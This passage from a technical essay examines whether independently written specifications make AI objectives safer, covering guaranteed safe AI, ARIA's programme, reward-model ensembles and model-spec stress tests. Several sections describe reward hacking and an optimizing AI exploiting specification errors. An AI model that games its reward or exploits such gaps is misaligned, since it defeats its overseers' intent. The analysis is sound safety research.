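Littlewood and Strigini observe that people shown a finished solution sometimes miss mistakes they would have been unlikely to make starting from scratch. In the experiments on checking specifications described earlier, participants likewise tended to approve faulty ones. Omissions are probably still harder for a reviewer to spot, because people are poor at noticing missing branches even in a diagram of something as familiar as a car.

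Before reading the formula, a reviewer could write down a few traces it should accept and a few it should reject. This could provide some of the benefit of a second author, because the reviewer records their expectations before the formula can influence them. It also takes far less time than writing a specification.

For programs, there is some evidence on how the methods compare. In a passage that Knight and Leveson quote, Avizienis suggested that combining versions without the usual verification and testing might cut costs and raise reliability. In *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, Shimeall and Leveson (1991) applied voting, checks that run inside the program, testing, code reading and automatic code analysis to independently written versions of a program. The dissertation on the experiment, *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault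 tolerance*, concludes that voting is no substitute for testing, and that voting among untested programs may not improve them enough for use where reliability matters.

More than half of the faults in the experiment were each found by only one of the five techniques. A project that relies on a single technique therefore risks missing many faults, which is a reason to divide a budget among several. But the experiment tested voting, not the investigation of every disagreement. The study also focused on which faults each technique finds, while a manager needs to know how many it finds per hour.

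### A worked budget

The choice depends on a project's circumstances. In an invented example, one author has written a specification that contains 20 errors, and the project has about 55 hours left.

- A second author needs 40 hours and also makes 20 errors. Each error that only one author makes produces one disagreement.
- A review takes 8 hours. Eight of the 20 errors look so plausible that no reviewer will notice them. Each review finds half of the others that remain.
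- Someone needs half an hour to judge each disagreement or each error that a reviewer reports, and always judges correctly.

If the two authors make *a* and *b* errors and share *m* of them, comparing their specifications finds *a* − *m* errors in the first but requires *a* + *b* − 2*m* judgements, many of which only reveal errors in the second.

| How the project uses its time | Hours | Errors found in the first specification |
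|---|---|---|
| One review | 11 | 6 |
| Six reviews | 54 | 11.8 |
| A second author who repeats 4 of the errors | 56 | 16 |
| A second author who repeats 8 | 52 | 12 |
| A second author who repeats 14 | 46 | 6 |

With less than 40 hours, the project has time only for reviews. With the full budget, the choice depends on whether reviewers overlook more errors than a second author repeats, because six reviews find nearly everything that reviews can find. Reviewers never notice 8 of the 20 errors, or 40 per cent, so the preferred choice changes when the second author repeats about 8. If reviewers overlooked 12 errors, a second author would be the better choice even when repeating half of the first author's errors.

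Combining the two works well if the project has a few more hours. One review, followed by a second specification whose author repeats 40 per cent of the remaining errors, finds about 14 errors in 62 hours. This assumes that the errors reviewers miss are no more likely than others to be shared between authors. If the same sentence in the requirement misleads both authors and reviewers, the combination will find fewer errors.

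### When drafts cost almost nothing

Producing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as producing one, but language models have greatly reduced that cost, as Jones notes on Shape of Code. Ron and colleagues describe agents as a cheap way to produce many versions. In the worked example, suppose a model writes the second specification, taking an hour of somebody's time instead of 40. If it makes 20 errors and repeats 8 of the first author's, the comparison finds 12 errors in 13 hours. One review would find 6 in 11 hours.

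Twelve of those 13 hours go on judging disagreements. With a human second author, judging also took 12 hours, but the total was 52. Because the model's draft takes so little time, its advantage over a review depends mainly on how long each judgement takes. If each took more than an hour and a quarter, perhaps because the commissioners had to hold a meeting, a review would take less time per error found. That threshold applies only if reviewers raise no false alarms. If half of their reports were mistaken, the model's draft would take less time per error found, however long each judgement took.

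The number of errors in the draft matters too. Suppose the model repeats 14 of the first author's errors, so that comparison can find only 6. If the draft contains 20 errors, finding those 6 takes 7 hours, which is still less than a review takes. At 28 errors the two take the same time, and at 60 the comparison takes 27 hours, nearly all of them spent correcting the model's errors.

The commissioners judge each group of equivalent drafts only once, so the number of questions need not grow in proportion to the number of drafts. Having a model do the judging would reduce their work further, but it would bring back the risk that the model repeats its own misreading.

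Models can also review specifications, which cuts the 8 hours in the same way. Judging then takes most of the time under either method, so the better method is the one that raises fewer false alarms per real error.

When a requirement changes, a project can compare the new specification with the old one. Vouk and McAllister describe this approach for programs. Before running the old and new versions against each other, engineers list the cases where the results should differ. They then investigate every unlisted difference and every listed difference that fails to appear. For temporal formulas, a solver could find the differences without any test cases. The comparison would catch mistakes made in the edit, but not errors carried over from the old specification.

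## Redundant authorship as a safety argument for AI objectives

Developers who only want fewer errors can judge a second author by the errors found when the two specifications are compared, but those who claim that an AI system is safe must also address the errors that remain. Separate authorship seems to offer a way to do this, because multiplying small probabilities together gives a tiny one. This argument is most tempting in *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of proposals in which a mathematical proof is only as good as the specification it refers to.

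### Proofs about AI systems

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

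In their formal definition, a policy π chooses the system's next action from what it has observed and done so far. The specification is a function ψ that gives each pair of policy π and world model *m* a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. In the warehouse, ψ might be the probability that no robot runs out of power in an aisle for a year, and the operator might require at least 0.999. The world model would have to cover batteries, gauges and traffic in the aisles.

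The proof does not protect against effects the model leaves out or harm the specification permits. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete account of everything people might want in every context). Hand-written rules for a few limited properties are at level 3.

### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, set out in *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would let another AI act only within agreed specifications. Teams would demonstrate the gatekeeper on a problem such as balancing an electricity grid.

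In November 2025 the programme called off its search for a team to develop specialized machine learning. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon without ARIA's help. His successor, Ammann, published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It moves £18 million into open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

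ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has moved its applications towards cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Its current targets have clearer specifications than a general-purpose AI agent would, so success with them would leave the hardest specification problem unsolved.

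Ammann expects that problem to become more important. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must audit carefully. Her plan includes tools that show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Where the proposals involve several people

Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Ammann proposes that isolated authors write the same specification, but both proposals involve more than one person or specification in other ways.

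Dalrymple and colleagues allow a set of specifications, or a probability distribution over them, because a single adequate specification is hard to write. They suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticize them and generate examples where two candidates differ. Such an example serves the same purpose as a distinguishing trace, but they don't require the candidates' authors to work separately.

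Stakeholders have a different role. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million for research on how groups could deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and bargain when their goals conflict. The aim is for the specification to serve the people it affects. Dalrymple had warned that specifications might not be adequately informed by all of them. Stakeholders might well notice an authoring error while deliberating, but if they agree on one text, there is no other version to compare it with.

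ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity projects, contains the closest thing to an independent check. It acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete and that a threat model may omit real attacks. A separate "red team" therefore spends one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break each system, and no organization can both build systems and attack them. Because the red team can watch the builders at work, it resembles a reviewer more than a second author. But it has an advantage over both, because a successful attack is evidence of a fault even if every specification allows it.

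The argument below is therefore a reconstruction of what a developer might claim for redundant authorship, not a position that Dalrymple or ARIA has taken.

### The argument in five steps

1. Each author's specification has only a small chance of containing a dangerous error.
2. The authors' errors are independent, or nearly so.
3. Comparing the specifications exposes every difference between them.
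4. Someone can judge each difference correctly.
5. The chance of an undetected dangerous error is therefore tiny.

If each specification has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous error and the errors are independent, two authors both make one with probability 1 in 10,000, and three with probability 1 in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the same calculation for physical redundancy, such as a vehicle that detects objects with several kinds of sensor, but do not apply it to authors. They state that if two components each fail at a rate of at most 1/*n* and their failures are independent, both fail at a rate of at most 1/*n*².

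The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. For AI objectives, each of them is doubtful.

### A rare error may not stay rare

No study has established how often specifications of AI objectives contain dangerous errors, so the 1 per cent is an assumption. In the surveys described earlier, people trained in LTL got between a fifth and two-thirds of their formulas wrong, although the sentences were short and few of the mistakes would have been dangerous.

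An error that affects few situations can still be dangerous if the system's objective rewards reaching them. Suppose the dock specification treats a battery as full when its gauge reads full, and the gauge reads too high in the cold. A person driving the robots would rarely run into the problem. An AI that schedules them for the fastest turnaround might discover that robots parked by the cold-store door are cleared to leave sooner, and send them all there.

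Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this under Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when a capable system optimizes against it. They also want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that further optimization gains nothing. That would help if the schedule only had to be fast enough, but commissioners often want the best possible result.

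Optimization also weakens the case for a second author. If two authors are both wrong about the same one plan in a billion, a random test will almost certainly miss it, but a system that searches for high-scoring plans may find it.

### Testing cannot confirm independence

Butler and Finelli show how much a reliability claim can depend on independence. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails when at least two of them do. If their failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, it has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

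The probability that two versions fail together has two parts:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + [P(A and B both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)]

Testing each version separately gives the product. The term in brackets is zero if the failures are independent, and engineers can learn its value only by observing the versions together. Showing that it is small enough for an extremely reliable system would take about as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

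Tests that find no coincident failures can mislead. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, while coincident failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal none. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 in 10 billion per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

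A model of how versions fail together doesn't solve the problem, because experiments can check the model only at failure rates high enough to observe. Butler and Finelli summarize this as "negative results are possible, but never positive results". An experiment can show that versions are dependent, as Knight and Leveson's did, but not that they are independent at the levels a critical system requires.

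Testing the five-step argument requires auditing pairs of specifications. Suppose a developer wants to confirm that two authors both make a dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If an auditor checks *n* pairs and finds no such case, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. The auditor would therefore have to check 30,000 pairs and find none. Language models could write that many specifications, but the auditor would have to be able to find dangerous errors that both authors had missed, and a developer with such an auditor would have little need for the second author.

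There are also good reasons to expect authors' errors to be dependent. Some cases are harder than others for everyone, as in the difficulty model, and language models often make the same mistakes. Guaranteed safe AI adds another common source of error, because a shared world model limits what authors can specify, much as a shared list of propositions does.

### Differences that are hard to find or settle

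When two LTL formulas share a vocabulary, software can find a difference between them whenever one exists. Specifications of AI objectives may be much harder to compare. Dalrymple and colleagues consider specifications whose logic relies on neural networks to recognize concepts such as "person" or "injury". For almost any concept, two separately trained networks will classify some inputs differently, often images that no camera would record. A search may find thousands of these differences and still miss the one that matters.

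Even a clear example may have no agreed answer. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition of harm that gives every outcome a utility from 0 to 1 and sets a default utility to represent what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative would have led to a better one.

Suppose two authors use this definition for a medical AI that decides against a treatment. The patient's condition ends up at 0.6, and would have reached 0.8 with the treatment. One author sets the default at 0.5, the patient's condition on arrival, so the decision causes no harm. The other sets it at 0.8, the usual result of good care, so the same decision is harmful. Neither author has made a logical error, and doctors might well disagree about which default to use. The comparison is still valuable because it shows the commissioners that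 they have to choose a default. If both authors had chosen 0.5, the commissioners might never have learned this.

Judges also make mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an author makes a dangerous error of their own, independently of the others. Let *c* be the chance that the requirement or world model contains a dangerous fault that every author follows, and *j* the chance that the judge settles a dangerous disagreement wrongly. If *k* authors who all err are assumed to make the same error, the chance that a dangerous error survives is

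*c* + (1 − *c*) × [*pᵏ* + *j* × (1 − *pᵏ* − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*)]

The table uses invented values: 1 per cent for *p*, 0.1 per cent for *c* and 5 per cent for *j*.

| Authors | Chance by multiplication alone | Chance with common faults and an imperfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1.1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.25% |

A second author is well worth adding because it cuts the risk to about a fifth. But the remaining risk is about 20 times higher than multiplication would give, even though the authors' errors are independent in this example. A third author slightly increases the risk, because each added author can introduce another dangerous error that the judge approves by mistake. In practice, a judge might be more careful when two specifications disagree with a third, but that would help only when the majority is right.

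Adding more authors cannot bring the risk below *c*, the chance of a fault in what they all share. To reduce *c*, the developer has to check the requirement and the world model by some other means.

### Objections to formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues answer several objections to the approach, including that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that a guarantee can allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. The resulting guarantee can be weak. With ε at one in a million and one step per second, the bound falls to about 92 per cent after a day.

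They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody can read. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This makes the assumptions easier to challenge if someone knows enough to do so.

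A more direct objection is that nobody can formalize a concept like harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult, but point out that most other approaches also need some formal statement of what the AI should do. They expect AI to make specifications easier to write and criticize. In the meantime, they recommend starting with narrow properties, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, or that AI hardware works only in a permitted area.

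Redundant authorship is much more convincing for properties like these because the specifications are short, software may be able to compare them completely, and an engineer can usually settle a disagreement. Independence remains a problem, since if two authors take their list of pathogens from the same database, both specifications will permit any pathogen the database leaves out. A narrow property also covers only part of what people fear from a capable AI, which might obtain a pathogen from a different machine.

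Another option is a conservative specification, which rules out more than necessary. For instance, a developer might require that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. This reduces the need to define harm precisely, but it would also rule out most of the jobs people want AI agents to do.

### Requiring the system to satisfy every version

A developer could avoid judging disagreements by requiring the system to satisfy all the authors' specifications at once. Logicians call this combination a *conjunction*. A dangerous behaviour then gets through only if every author wrongly allows it. The verifier can deal with each specification separately. If it proves that the system violates the first with probability at most δ₁, the second with probability at most δ₂, and so on, the system satisfies all of them with probability at least

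1 − (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₖ)

This holds whether or not the violations are independent. It says nothing about whether the authors' errors are.

The cost is that a single author can forbid something the commissioners want. Suppose each author wrongly allows 5 per cent of dangerous behaviours and wrongly forbids 5 per cent of good ones. If their errors are independent, the result is:

| Authors | Dangerous behaviour allowed | Good behaviour forbidden |
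|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Five | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

When authors share errors, requiring both specifications to allow a behaviour adds less safety and forbids less good behaviour. If two authors repeat 40 per cent of each other's errors, the combined specification allows 2 per cent of dangerous behaviour and forbids 8 per cent of good behaviour. The developer then loses nearly as much usefulness as if the errors were independent, but gains much less safety.

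The conjunction of the three dock formulas is equivalent to `(F full) and G(leave implies full)`, which prevents every departure with a flat battery. But it also requires the battery to fill at some point, so a robot with a broken charger cannot satisfy it, and a verifier would have to reject every controller for that robot. All three formulas also forbid a robot with a partly charged battery to leave, so the conjunction keeps it in the dock even during a fire.

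Forbidding more behaviour therefore makes a system safer only if it still has something safe to do. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues want a guaranteed safe system to have a backup controller. They note that nobody can safely switch off the controller of a moving car.

One proposal for self-driving cars is a "rulebook" that ranks rules by priority. A robot with a rulebook could break a rule about charging to obey a more important one about fires. Ranking resolves conflicts between rules that can't all be satisfied at once, but the rules' authors could also get the ranking wrong.

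Averaging is riskier because, if only one author notices a danger, that author's specification hardly affects the result. If a developer scores a policy by its average over 100 specifications, a policy that completely violates one of them and satisfies the rest still scores 0.99.

### Reward models with the same weaknesses

Developers of language models already combine several versions of an objective. A *reward model* learns from people's judgements to score answers, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Reward hacking* occurs when the language model raises its score without giving people more of what they want. An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. Taking the lowest works much like a conjunction, because an answer scores highly only if every reward model gives it a high score.

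In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent reward hacking. Reward models that were about equally accurate on ordinary data gave quite different scores once a language model had been optimized against one of them, so combining them reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members were trained separately from the start did better than those whose members differed only in the last stage of training.

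But reward hacking remained, because ensemble members shared some errors. When all of them overvalued answers formatted as lists, for instance, the language model could raise every score by writing more lists. The members had learned from the same human judgements, much as N-version programmers work from the same document.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The models differed considerably, although their developers had trained them for similar purposes, but they also tended to overvalue common words. Comparing the models would reveal many of the differences but not a preference they all shared.

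These experiments are closer to AI objectives than the N-version experiments are, but reward models are not specifications in the sense used here. Nobody can read a reward model to see what it requires. Two reward models will also almost never give exactly the same scores, so developers have to decide how large a difference is worth investigating.

### Experts who write rewards for the same task

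People also make similar mistakes when they write reward functions by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts in reinforcement learning design rewards for a small game. In the game, an animal moves around a grid with food in one place and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the aim is for it to spend as little time hungry as possible.

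The experts typically rewarded each situation according to how good it seemed on its own, but a learning algorithm maximizes the total reward over time. Suppose an expert awards 1 point when the animal is neither hungry nor thirsty, half a point when it is only hungry, and nothing when it is thirsty. An animal that stays beside the water earns about half a point per step. One that travels back and forth between food and water might be fully satisfied for a quarter of the time, only hungry for another quarter, and thirsty for the rest. That averages 0.375 points per step, so the algorithm would learn to stay by the water and starve.

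These invented numbers look sensible, and a second expert who used the same method might choose similar ones. The two reward functions would then differ in detail but favour the same bad behaviour. Comparing the numbers would reveal only unimportant differences. To find the bad behaviour, someone would have to train an agent on each function and watch what it did.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts fitted their reward functions to the learning algorithm they were using, so a function that worked with one algorithm could fail with another. If all the authors test their work with the same algorithm, they can share this error too.

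### Disagreement over written rules

AI companies publish documents in ordinary language that describe how their models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between models to look for faults in these documents. They generated requests that forced a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases.

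Companies have different rules, so their models may disagree without any fault in the documents. A more useful test compared five OpenAI models with OpenAI's document. Cases with high disagreement had 5 to 13 times the usual rate of frequent violations. In such cases, the researchers found principles that contradicted each other and passages open to several interpretations. Three models that judged whether responses followed the document agreed only moderately, which suggests that the text did not settle many cases.

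This is the best evidence so far that comparison can improve a statement of what an AI should do. The models were responding to users, not writing specifications, but each response reflects how the model interpreted the rules. However, the study selected cases where the models disagreed, so it does not measure how many faults lie in cases where they all respond alike.

### What a developer can claim

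A disagreement between two specifications proves that at least one is wrong if the commissioners know what they want, and shows them something they still need to decide if they don't. Either result is useful without any assumption about independence.

The value of agreement depends on how often a second author repeats the first one's errors. Let *a* be the chance that the second author agrees with a correct specification, and *s* the chance that they agree with a dangerously wrong one. Agreement changes the odds that the first specification is right as follows:

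odds after agreement = odds before × *a*/*s*

Suppose the first specification has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerously wrong, which gives odds of 19 to 1 that it isn't. In the table, *a* is 95 per cent.

| Chance that the second author repeats the error (*s*) | Chance that the agreed specification is dangerously wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 33% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5.2% |

The middle row uses roughly the rate at which another program repeated the most common failures in the experiment with AI agents. The last row describes a faulty requirement that every author follows. Agreement is then slight evidence of an error, because authors sometimes disagree about a correct specification.

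A developer rarely knows which row applies, and so cannot multiply the authors' error rates and present the result as the chance that the specification is dangerous. In the AI system's safety case, the developer can still reasonably list the disagreements between separate authors and explain how the commissioners settled them.
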